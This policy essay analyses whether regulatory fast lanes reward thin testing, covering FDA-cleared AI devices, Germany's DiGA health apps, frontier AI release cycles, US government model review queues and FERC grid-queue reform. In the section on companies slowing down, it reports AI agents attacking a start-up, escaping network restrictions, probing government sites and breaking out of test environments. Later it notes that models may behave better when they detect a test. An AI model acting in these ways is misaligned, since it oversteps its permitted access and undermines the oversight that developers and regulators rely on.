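TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) covered the paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues in September. The researchers looked for trial registrations in the FDA's public summaries of every AI device it had authorized by December 5, 2025. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for published results.

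Researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 medical AI devices to a registered trial. Of those 34, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Heart devices were more likely than average to have a trial (12 of 126), and radiology devices were less likely (three of 1,059).

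The true number of tested devices is probably higher, because some of the FDA's summaries were unavailable and the search could miss unregistered trials and studies that companies kept private. It could also miss trials that hospitals ran after clearance, since the FDA's summaries would not mention them. But even if the researchers missed nine out of ten tested devices, only about 2 percent of devices would have had their effects on patients tested.

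The study had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it is also unclear how much of this is particular to AI. Some products don't need a trial that counts deaths; an accuracy test may be enough for software that only measures the angle of a bone.

Abulibdeh and colleagues give several reasons why companies skip patient trials. Investors value a start-up largely for getting clearance, and insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not it has been shown to help. A trial can also take so long that the company replaces the software before the trial ends. The paper doesn't measure how much each reason matters, but all of them would apply even to a company with no competitors.

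### Does the thin evidence come from racing?

The recall study and the count of trials cannot show whether fast lanes push developers to cut safety corners, because the researchers did not record whether a company had a close rival, when that rival was likely to file, or whether the company had shortened its tests.

The 510(k) route is also a poor example of a race. The number of clearances isn't limited, so one company's clearance doesn't prevent another's. Coming second may even be an advantage, because a follower can use the pioneer's device as its predicate. Stern's finding that pioneers waited longer for approval is consistent with this, although it concerned higher-risk devices. The simplest explanation for the missing trials is that the standard for clearance doesn't require them.

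Researchers could also look for an additional effect of racing. The FDA publishes the filing date and product type of each cleared device, so they could find devices whose competitors filed within a few months and compare them with similar devices that had no close competitor. If racing shortens testing, the first group should have smaller or fewer clinical studies and more recalls in the first two years. Researchers would have to compare companies of similar size, because recalls differ so much between public and private companies.

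### Germany's fast track for health apps

Since 2020, Germany has had a fast lane for health apps that lets companies supply some of their evidence late. Doctors can prescribe approved apps, called DiGA (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*), and public health insurers pay for them. The apps treat conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity.

Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and benefit to patients, according to the annual report of GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers. If the company has not yet proved the benefit, BfArM can list a lower-risk app provisionally. The company then has 12 months to supply the proof, or 24 with an extension. Apps in a higher risk class, IIb, must have the proof from the start.

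An app must meet the European safety rules for medical devices before it can apply for a provisional listing, so the listing mainly postpones the proof that the app works. If the app doesn't work, patients lose time they could have spent on a better treatment, and insurers lose money.

The lane has no fixed number of slots, unlike the FDA's TEMPO pilot, and no closing date for applications. The entry standard seems to keep some apps out. According to the German health ministry, more than 200 companies had applied by December 2024, when 56 apps were on the list.

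#### What happened to the apps

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, 60 of them provisionally.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Provisional at first, later removed | 16 |

Of the 50 provisional apps whose trial period had ended, about two-thirds gained a permanent place, though one in five of these had to accept a narrower range of uses. The insurers say the other 16 failed to prove a benefit. That doesn't always mean a study came out badly. McKinsey (2025) counted ten removals by mid-2025, four of them requested by the companies.

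Germany has been better at getting the postponed evidence than the FDA was with the drug companies' follow-up studies from 2008. More German companies deliver it, probably because those that don't can expect to lose their listing.

But the deadline is not always firm. BfArM removed the migraine app sinCephalea from its list after 24 months because it saw no proof of a benefit. A court ordered the agency to restore the app while the company challenged the decision, and the company became insolvent during the case. By the time the app left the list for good in January 2026, insurers had spent more than three years paying the price the company had set.

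#### How good are the trials?

*DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), by the app makers' association SVDGV, cites an analysis in which every permanently listed app had been tested in a randomized controlled trial. Most American AI devices have far less evidence behind them. The app makers had a strong reason to run these trials, since their apps could not stay on the list without proof.

A randomized trial can still be a poor guide to everyday use. Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, who co-wrote a review of the trials, said in a July 2025 press release on the news service idw that an app's measured effectiveness is in serious doubt if the results do not generalize. People who volunteer for an app trial may be more motivated than the average patient. They also usually know whether they got the app, which can influence how they rate their own symptoms.

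#### Did companies apply early because they could?

Four out of five apps entered the list before their makers had proved a benefit, and many makers were far from proving one. Of the 34 apps that later became permanent, only four did so within the standard 12 months, and 15 took exactly 24 months. FDA decisions also bunched at review deadlines, but the app makers may simply have used all the time they had, since their apps stayed on sale throughout.

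They also had a financial reason to apply early. A company sets its own price for the first year, and a negotiated price applies from the 13th month. The companies' own prices average €544, usually for 90 days of use, and negotiated prices average €227. If BfArM removes an app, the company must normally repay what it received after the first year, but it keeps the first year's income.

Suppose doctors prescribe an app 100 times a month and its study takes 20 months. If the study succeeds, a company that applied before the study gains 20 extra months of sales at the negotiated price, or about €454,000. (It would have had a year of setting its own price either way.) If the study fails, the company keeps a year's sales at its own price, about €653,000, whereas it would have earned nothing by waiting. Leaving out the costs of running the app, applying early is therefore worth more to a company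 whose app doesn't work, which suggests that companies with doubtful products have the most reason to hurry under these rules.

Companies rarely got rich this way. Insurers spent an average of about €470,000 on each removed app in its first year, and nine DiGA companies had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025.

Companies applied with less evidence than a permanent listing required. The rules and prices are enough to explain this, and the companies were not competing for places on the list. Being early did not guarantee a large share of the market. The obesity app zanadio joined the list a year before its competitor Oviva Direkt, but in 2025 patients activated Oviva Direkt 307,000 times and zanadio 25,000 times. The insurers attribute Oviva Direkt's growth largely to marketing.

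The German figures don't show what the companies would have done without provisional listing. Some would have finished their trials first. Others might have run out of money or never built an app, in which case provisional listing led to evidence that would not otherwise exist.

It is also unclear how many of the apps use AI. Many offer exercises or a structured course of therapy, which don't require it. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from the first-year price caps that apply to some companies.

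#### Changes to the rules

Recent reforms mostly change how much companies earn once their apps are on the list. The law now provides for part of the price to depend on results, and a draft regulation would make companies report how long patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. The first reports would be due in April 2027. Discounts for widely used apps start in 2027. Draft wording quoted by SVDGV set minimum discounts of 2 percent for apps with more than 3,000 uses a year and 30 percent for those with more than 100,000.

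Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) describes a further proposal to cut an app's price by the share of users who stop using it within 28 days. SVDGV objects that some patients stop because they have reached their goal or gone into the hospital. The cut would give companies a reason to make apps that people keep using, whether or not the apps improve their health.

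Companies still have a reason to apply before their evidence is ready. In August 2026, the insurers' association AOK-Bundesverband went further in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), calling for an end to provisional listing and to manufacturers setting their own prices in the first year. BVMed, which represents medical technology companies, considers the insurers' conclusions one-sided and says some demands for evidence are opaque or very high.

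If Germany abolished provisional listing, researchers could see how much the policy had affected companies. Those that had applied early only because the rules allowed it should then apply later, with finished trials. If the number of new apps collapsed instead, many companies had probably needed the early income to pay for their trials.

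## Would a government queue shorten testing at frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies already race each other for customers, so a government queue would only add to existing pressure to release quickly. R&D World (2026) reports that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in the first months of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023. An extra week of testing now takes up about 14 percent of the typical gap, up from about 4 percent in 2023.

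R&D World credits these figures to a tracker that it doesn't name, so readers can't easily check which releases were counted. Other counts also show a large speed-up since 2023, but it may have stopped. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts releases across many companies and finds one every 17.4 days in 2023 and every 4.3 days in 2025. The average gap between models that took the outright lead on benchmarks fell from 147 days to 16, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz finds in *Model Release Exhaustion* that the major labs' release rate has been flat since November 2025, with a large improvement about every three and a half months.

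*The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the best model keeps its place for 41 days on average. Between just under 10 percent and about 40 percent of a model's users are still using it five months after signing up. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company that spends another month on testing could therefore lose most of its time in the lead, though gaining a month probably wouldn't give it a lasting hold on the market.

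### Has testing become shorter?

The best-known report of shortened testing is Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in the Financial Times in April 2025. It reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, when they had previously had months. Some testers had less than a week for the o3 model, compared with about six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the tests. Criddle's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

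That reply may be partly right, since automation lets testers run more checks in a week. But a danger that took skilled people two months to find could easily be missed in a few days. The account also relies on unnamed sources and is more than a year and a half old. Comparable figures for the models of late 2026 don't seem to be public. If the account is accurate, competition for customers was enough to cut testing from months to days without a government queue.

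A company's own safety rules can also depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from releasing a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

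The framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area where a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

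Under these conditions, OpenAI cannot simply copy a careless competitor. But if an early slot led another developer to release a poorly protected model, OpenAI could still respond by relaxing its own safeguards, even if it had never wanted the slot.

### Companies have also slowed down

OpenAI has twice interrupted work on its most capable models in 2026. It explained the first slowdown in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its AI agents had attacked the start-up Hugging Face during the summer, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expected longer release cycles as a result and reported that safety monitoring would add 20 percent to the computing power used in development. In September, OpenAI's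 *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

The second interruption began after an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

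Anthropic also made changes after its models broke out of test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

Companies will evidently give up some time when something has gone visibly wrong, but that doesn't show that they test for long enough beforehand. Both of OpenAI's interruptions followed an incident, and lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. The company wants all the leading labs to adopt common limits, which would reduce the disadvantage of pausing for each of them.

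Newer procedures could protect testing before an incident happens. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper describes a full safety case, which is a thorough argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and the company now reviews a model before it moves to the next stage.

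AI companies have also begun to embed outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish their findings independently, though both companies can redact some information and OpenAI can ask for delays. An evaluator who follows a model through development doesn't have to fit all the work into the last week before release, when the pressure to launch is greatest. The arrangements are too new to tell whether a critical finding would delay a launch.

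### What the US government asks for

The June 2026 executive order sets up a narrow review of AI models' hacking ability. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days' early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

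Unlike a drug company, which sends the FDA its own test results, an AI developer gives officials the model, which they can test themselves. The order doesn't list any safety tests that the developer must finish first, so there is no entry standard that an application with little testing behind it could wrongly pass. Officials may well catch a dangerous hacking ability that the company missed. But a benchmark of hacking ability would not show whether the company had skipped other tests, such as whether the model can help people make biological weapons.

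The order built on existing agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release if the developer volunteers them. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many of the other leading labs joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

The export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 showed that officials can delay a release regardless of what the order says. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, until July 1, and OpenAI waited up to 12 days from June 26 for clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The two delays overlapped for five days in late June, but there is no public evidence that either company had to wait for officials to finish with the other.

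The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) agrees with the Center for American Progress that the program isn't really voluntary. A Lawfare article points to milder pressure, since a company that sells to the federal government may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Either way, a developer has to allow for some delay but can't find out how long it will be or how to shorten it. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner noted that it was still unclear who has access to it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they face a review.

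#### Does it pay to sign up early?

The order doesn't reward companies for being first. It doesn't limit the number of models under review, promise early participants a quicker decision or penalize late ones. The secret framework could contain such terms, but events so far don't suggest that early participants get easier treatment. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to let the government test their models, and it became the first to have models forced off the market. OpenAI, the other early participant, then had to limit a launch.

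The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, doesn't seem to reward speed either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies signed together, so none was early, and neither report mentions a quicker review for signatories.

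That could change if the agreement becomes law. The White House is considering this, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and companies that help write the rules may get rules that suit them. But they would have this advantage because they are large and well connected, and they could not have gained it by testing less.

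A developer that expects decisions to depend on favoritism would gain more from lobbying than from filing a week sooner. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes the related point that officials who help choose trusted partners can give some companies an advantage over others.

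### When would a queue add to the pressure?

If the government can start every review as soon as a company files, no queue forms. An extra day of testing then delays release by one day, as it would without a review. An early slot would give a company no advantage, so competition for customers would remain the only reason to hurry.

A queue forms when reviewers can't keep up. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted in May that CAISI had the resources for the 90-day reviews in an earlier draft of the order. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period with six model releases. At that rate, the government would have an average of six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, or two if each took 30 days, the limit in the final order. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials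 had done "no hiring of experts" for the work.

The queue could keep growing even if companies file only two models in the time it takes to review one. Suppose one team takes 30 days to review each model and companies file six models every 90 days. The team finishes only three in that time, so the wait grows by about a day every day. A company that spends one more day testing before it files then gets its answer about two days later, because it files a day later and waits a day longer. Without the queue, it would get its answer only one day later.

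With three review teams, the queue would sometimes be long and sometimes empty, but it would not keep growing. A standard formula for random arrivals gives an average wait of about 13 days before a review starts, or three days with four teams. An extra day of testing would delay a company by only one day on average, because the queue would, on average, be the same length if the company filed a day later.

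The pressure therefore depends on whether the queue is growing rather than on how long it is. This assumes that officials take models in the order they arrive, which the US government has not said it does. The average can also understate the pressure when two companies are racing. If a company knows that a rival will file tomorrow, filing first saves it 30 days with one busy team, or about ten with three. Thirty days is nearly three-quarters of the time that a leading model usually stays on top, so an early slot could then be worth a good part of the market prize.

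Two things reduce the value of an early place in the queue. The order concerns release to partners outside the company, so a developer can keep using the model for its own research while it waits. The developer can also use the wait to test. If it files early and its staff spend the next six weeks looking for faults, it tests for less time before submission, but its users may get a better-tested model.

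In the second case, the developer may keep changing the model while testing it, so the government would have examined a different version from the one that reaches the public. OpenAI's critics made a similar complaint in Criddle's article, which reported that the company had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models.

### A month's lead against a failed review

A company that skips tests to file sooner is also more likely to fail the review. Whether skipping tests saves time overall depends on how many days the company gains by filing sooner, how many it would lose by failing, and how much skipping tests raises its chance of failing.

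Suppose a company can save seven days by skipping some tests. If its model then fails review, the company needs 30 days to repair it and 30 more for a second review. Without a queue, skipping the tests saves time on average only if they would have lowered the chance of failure by less than about 12 percentage points (7/60).

If the queue is also growing, and the wait is 30 days when the company first files, each day's delay in filing sets the company back two days, so filing a week sooner gains it 14. If a model that fails has to rejoin at the back, the company files again 90 days after its first attempt and loses 180 days. If the model keeps its place while the company repairs it, the company still loses only 60.

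| Situation | Days gained by skipping a week of tests | Days lost by failing | Skipping pays if it raises the chance of failure by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 7 | 60 | 12 points |
| Growing queue, failed models go to the back | 14 | 180 | 8 points |
| Growing queue, failed models keep their place | 14 | 60 | 23 points |

A queue doesn't always encourage companies to test less. It gives them more to gain by filing early, but if failed models go to the back, it gives them even more to lose by failing, so they have more reason to be careful than they would without a queue. The danger is a queue that lets a company secure a place with an unready model and fix it later.

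The table gives every day equal value, which probably understates the harm of failing. A model usually has about 41 days at the top, so one that arrives 60 days late could miss all of them, and the company would lose most of what it was racing for. Failure is also worse when it happens in public. Anthropic lost only 19 days, but it had to withdraw models that customers were already using. However, a company that is short of money or about to lose its lead may value the next two weeks far more than two weeks in the spring.

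These calculations hold only if reviewers would notice what the company skipped. Whether a model is covered depends on its hacking ability, but developers don't know how officials decide the rest. Khan called the system "almost vibes-based." *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) calls for more stable rules. When review is unpredictable, a company can't count on an extra week of testing to improve its chances, so it has less to gain from doing it.

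Skipping tests for dangers that officials don't check has no effect on a company's chance of failing the government's check, and the company benefits from skipping them in every row of the table. With one overloaded team, the benefit is twice as large. A growing queue would therefore put the most pressure on tests for dangers outside the government's benchmark, where the company's own staff and the evaluators working inside it may be the only people looking.

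## How could a fast lane reward early applicants without rewarding thin testing?

A regulator can favor early applicants without encouraging them to file unready products, because it only has to prevent one of the five steps that lead from a fast-lane slot to a harmed user. Different designs prevent different steps, and some cost much more than others.

The table uses the example of two developers competing for one slot to make a rough comparison of ways the regulator could award it. The slot is always worth 100, and the losses from faults and delay are the same as before. With no slot, each developer tested for 7.8 months and 2 percent of serious faults remained.

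| How the regulator awards the slot | Months of testing | Faults that survive | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to file | 3.75 | 15% | 80 |
| First to file, but lost if a fault emerges | 5.3 | 7% | 41 |
| First to file, six-month minimum | 6.0 | 5% | 31 |
| Whoever tests longer is likelier to win | 25 | Almost none | 25 |
| Draw among all who file in a long window | 7.8 | 2% | 18 |
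| Same reward for every qualifier | 7.8 | 2% | 18 |
| First to file, 11-month minimum | 11.0 | 0.4% | 13 |

### Checking the tests before assigning the slot

A firm entry standard keeps thin applications from getting past the regulator. In the example, a six-month minimum leads both developers to test for exactly six months and eliminates two-thirds of the faults that remained in the open race.

A stricter standard can do better than having no slot. Without a slot, developers stop testing about three months short of the 11 months that would be best for society. The extra testing costs a developer about 1.6, after subtracting the savings from fewer faults. An even chance of winning a slot worth 4 is worth 2, which exceeds that cost. A fast lane can therefore give developers a reason to run tests they would otherwise skip, even if the slot isn't very valuable.

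The regulator has to check an applicant's evidence before assigning it a place. TEMPO's opening email needs no safety data, so it would be a poor basis for assigning places if applicants were racing for them.

The main drawback is that officials must decide in advance which tests matter. If they choose badly, every applicant spends months on the wrong ones. A pass mark also gives developers no reason to do more than it requires.

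### Windows and draws

If the regulator treats everyone who files by a closing date alike, a developer gains nothing by filing a week before its rival. If there are too few slots, the regulator can assign them by lottery. Exclusivity is easier to divide than a place at the front of the line, which only one company can hold. For example, the FDA let generic drug makers that filed on the same day share the exclusivity given to the first filer.

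If a draw among developers who apply within a set window decides who gets the fast-lane slot, developers test for 7.8 months, as they would if there were no slot, provided the window stays open at least that long. A short window can be worse than an open race. If it closed after three months, both developers would stop testing then to enter the draw, and 22 percent of faults would remain.

A draw may also give the slot to the worse of two acceptable products. And companies would have a reason to enter several near-identical products, or the same product through several subsidiaries, so the regulator would need to limit each developer to one entry.

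Early applicants can still benefit, because a company that files in one of the first few windows may get a slot before a later applicant has built anything. But filing a few days before another company in the same window gives no advantage.

### Rewarding everyone who qualifies

Priority review vouchers already work roughly like this. A developer doesn't have to beat its rivals, but it may still hurry a little to get paid sooner. If it discounts future income by 10 percent a year, a reward of 100 loses about 0.8 in value for each month of delay, so the developer would test for 6.7 months rather than 7.8.

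Rewarding every applicant that qualifies is hard to fund. A regulator can waive fees or give free advice to all of them, but it can't put them all at the front of the line. If it promises them all a quick review without hiring more reviewers, it will cause rushed decisions like those that followed the FDA's deadlines.

Under a narrower version, the regulator could reward every developer that files a new kind of product before official guidelines exist. The date the guidelines come out would then become a deadline, so the reward should shrink gradually rather than vanish on that day.

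### Ranking applicants by their evidence

A regulator could go further and make careful testing the way to win. In the example, this means turning the odds around, so that A wins with chance a/(a + b) instead of b/(a + b). When both developers test for the same time, t, neither wants to change if

V/(4t) + 50e^(−0.5t) = 1

The left side is the developer's gain from another month of testing, through better odds of winning and fewer faults, and the right side is the cost of that month. With V = 100, each developer tests for about 25 months. By then almost no faults remain, so the last year or more of testing does little for safety. Each developer keeps testing because another month raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point.

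Ranking is still better for society than the open race, with a loss of 25 instead of 80. But if patients are waiting for the product and each month of delay adds a loss of 5 instead of 1, the total is 125 under ranking and 95 under the open race, so rewarding effort could do more harm than rewarding speed.

How well ranking works depends heavily on the slot's value, V. With V = 20, ranking gives about 9.4 months of testing and a cost of 14, close to the lowest possible cost of 13. A regulator with a more valuable slot could get a similar result by capping the credit for testing. If testing beyond 11 months earned no credit, both developers would stop at 11.

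Sensible officials would judge real applications by which dangers the developer tested for, how many cases it used and whether outsiders ran the tests. They wouldn't rank applications by months of testing, because that would reward slow work. Judging the tests themselves requires a good measure of test quality, which may exist for medical software that reads scans but is mostly lacking for frontier models.

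### Taking the slot away

The regulator can also make a slot worth less to a careless developer. It can send deficient applications to the back of the queue during review, and cancel the slot if a serious fault emerges after release.

In the example, canceling the slot lengthens testing from 3.75 to 5.3 months and halves the share of faults that survive. If the developer has already received half the slot's value before the cancellation, it tests for only about 4.6 months.

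A developer that will lose its slot if a fault is found also has a reason to hide the fault. Device makers' reports are unreliable even without this incentive. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research finding that the FDA let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. It would be safer to suspend the benefit while a developer repairs a fault it reported promptly, and to cancel it permanently only if the developer concealed the fault or left out a failed test.

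### Releasing the product in stages

If a product reaches a small group first, a fault that the developer and the regulator missed may be found before it reaches everyone else. Suppose a tenth of users get the product in the first stage and half of the missed faults show up there. The average missed fault then costs society 275 instead of 500, and the developer 55 instead of 100.

Staged release makes a fault cost the developer less, so the developer tests less. With no race for a slot, testing falls from 7.8 to 6.6 months, and the cost to society falls only from 18 to 17. With a first-come slot worth 100, the result is much worse, because each developer would keep testing less than the other until neither tested at all. Adding the six-month minimum prevents this and brings the cost down to 20, compared with 31 for the minimum alone. Staged release therefore helps when added to an entry standard,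 but using it instead of one would be dangerous.

It also depends on someone studying what happens in the first stage. Hilzenrath reports that a KFF Health News analysis of FDA records, published in September 2026, found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule.

Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the manufacturer had provided "limited safety data." The agency approved it in 2021 and required a further safety study of 300 patients. By the fall of 2025, the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was meant to evaluate. In April 2026, the agency proposed withdrawing the drug's approval.

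Tavneos is an extreme case, and the overall record is more mixed. Of the 1,636 required studies open in September 2024, 1,147 (70 percent) were on schedule, according to RAPS. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing* explains that "on schedule" includes studies that aren't due to start yet, which makes companies look more punctual. The count also leaves out studies that companies finished in earlier years, which makes them look less punctual. Companies owed the agency 750 annual progress reports that year and did not submit 101 of them (13 percent) during the year.

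Siebert and colleagues reported more encouraging results in a study that RAPS covered in July 2026. Companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. But only 59 of the 370 drugs examined had such trials, and companies published the results of safety trials less often than those of effectiveness trials.

Accelerated approval of drugs is the closest comparison to a fast lane that postpones evidence, because a follow-up trial has to confirm that the drug works after it is approved. RAPS reports that 54 percent of 177 such trials, for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021, missed their due date. Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 trials overdue in January 2026 (*The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*). Half of those were more than about four and a half months late, and seven were more than a year late.

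A five-month delay may be tolerable for a drug that stays on the market for decades, but a frontier model could be replaced in that time, perhaps more than once. The study would then cover a product that few people still use. A fast lane for AI that postpones evidence therefore needs a penalty that takes effect automatically, so that no official has to decide to punish a popular product. Germany's rules for health apps come closer to such a penalty than American drug rules do.

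### How the electricity grid dropped first come, first served

US electricity regulators have tried to prioritize power projects by how ready they are instead of by who applied first. Before a new power plant or battery can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study what upgrades the project would require. Many operators used to take requests one at a time in the order they arrived, so developers had a reason to get in line before they knew what they would build. Some were "squatting" on several requests when they expected to complete only one project, which slowed the line for others, according to National Law Review.

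In Order No. 2023, issued that year, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) replaced this system with one it calls "first-ready, first-served." According to Jenner & Block's *FERC Order No. 2023*, operators now study requests in groups, and every request filed before a window closes has the same priority.

FERC also made it harder to hold a place with an unready project. A developer must show when it files that it controls 90 percent of the land it needs. FERC had proposed 100 percent, according to Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023's Implications for Interconnection Reform*. The developer must also post deposits that rise to 10 percent of its share of grid upgrade costs before the last detailed study, and to 20 percent when it signs the connection agreement. It may pay a penalty if it withdraws late. Linklaters' *FERC Adopts Major Interconnection Process Reforms*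 notes that FERC dropped the option of proving readiness in other ways, such as a signed contract to sell the power.

The order thus combines an entry standard, a window and a penalty for filing too soon. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a FERC rule on speeding up grid connections (Farah and Camacho, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds FERC rule to speed up clean energy grid connections*), so the approach seems to be on firm legal ground.

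It has yet to show that it saves time, and a fairer order of service doesn't add engineers to do the studies. In June 2026 Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean energy companies, saw "significant progress" by grid operators but no evidence yet that they were handling requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*). In November FERC approved further changes at MISO, a large grid operator in the middle of the country. MISO had said that without them its study cycles, covering about 125 gigawatts of projects, would be delayed (Howland, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). The same month, Clean Air Task Force's *Right on Queue* offered policymakers seven principles for improving the queues.

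Missing a window can also cause a long delay. The nuclear company Oklo said its 750-megawatt project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed the current cycle at PJM, the region's grid operator. FERC rejected Oklo's request to be let back in, according to Howland's *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*.

A wait that long would remove much of the benefit of a window for AI. Suppose a developer in the example must choose between filing now and testing until the next window, with the same chance of a slot in either. It will file now after as little as 3.4 months of testing if the next window is 18 months away, but only after at least 6.5 months if the next window is three months away. Frequent windows are therefore much safer than annual ones.

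The comparison with AI is limited because FERC was mainly trying to get rid of speculative requests, not unsafe power plants. Checking that a company controls a piece of land is also easier than checking that it has tested a model properly.

### Who could lose from stricter rules?

Meeting an entry standard takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Tests that cost $2 million would use up 20 percent of a start-up's $10 million budget but only 2 percent of a larger company's $100 million budget. Cash deposits have the same problem unless the regulator scales them to the applicant's income.

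The regulator could run some tests for free, publish its requirements early and advise inexperienced applicants. The FDA's breakthrough designation suggests that such advice can help. Lowering the standard for small companies would be a bad solution, because they may already have the most reason to rush.

Developers may also try to pass the tests rather than make their products safer. A company that knows which scans the regulator will use can tune its software to them, and a frontier model may behave better when it detects a test. Keeping some of the scans secret until after filing would make that tuning harder. For frontier models, outside evaluators could choose some of the tests during development.

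Staffing may be the hardest problem. The FDA has more than 1,000 open jobs after losing many staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A regulator that can't fill its existing posts will struggle to check every application before it assigns a slot.

Software could do part of this work. R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality* recommends using AI to check tobacco product applications for completeness, compare tables and find contradictions. The FDA's tobacco center cut its backlog by about 70 percent in 2025 and cleared the queue for its first administrative check. The institute presents AI as a way to build on this progress, not as its cause. But applicants can easily fake completeness by having AI fill in every section, so people would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

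The regulator can save more time by drawing lots before it checks the files. Suppose 60 companies apply for ten slots, each check takes 100 hours and half the files fail. Checking every file first would take 6,000 hours. If the regulator instead checks files in a random order and stops once it has filled the slots, it needs about 20 checks, or 2,000 hours. Under both methods, a company whose testing is too thin to pass the check doesn't get a slot.

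### A specimen rule

The following rule would apply to a fast lane for AI products that already need approval, such as medical software. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set its own.

1. **Tests.** The regulator publishes the required tests at least 12 months before the first window closes. It keeps some test cases secret and runs them after the developer files.
2. **Windows.** A window closes every three months. The filing date within a window makes no difference, and each developer, including its affiliates, may enter one product.
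3. **Draw.** After the window closes, the regulator draws a random order and checks the files in that order. It gives a slot only to a file that meets the entry standard.
4. **Deficient files.** A developer whose file fails the check loses a deposit scaled to its income and sits out the next two windows. It can still use ordinary review.
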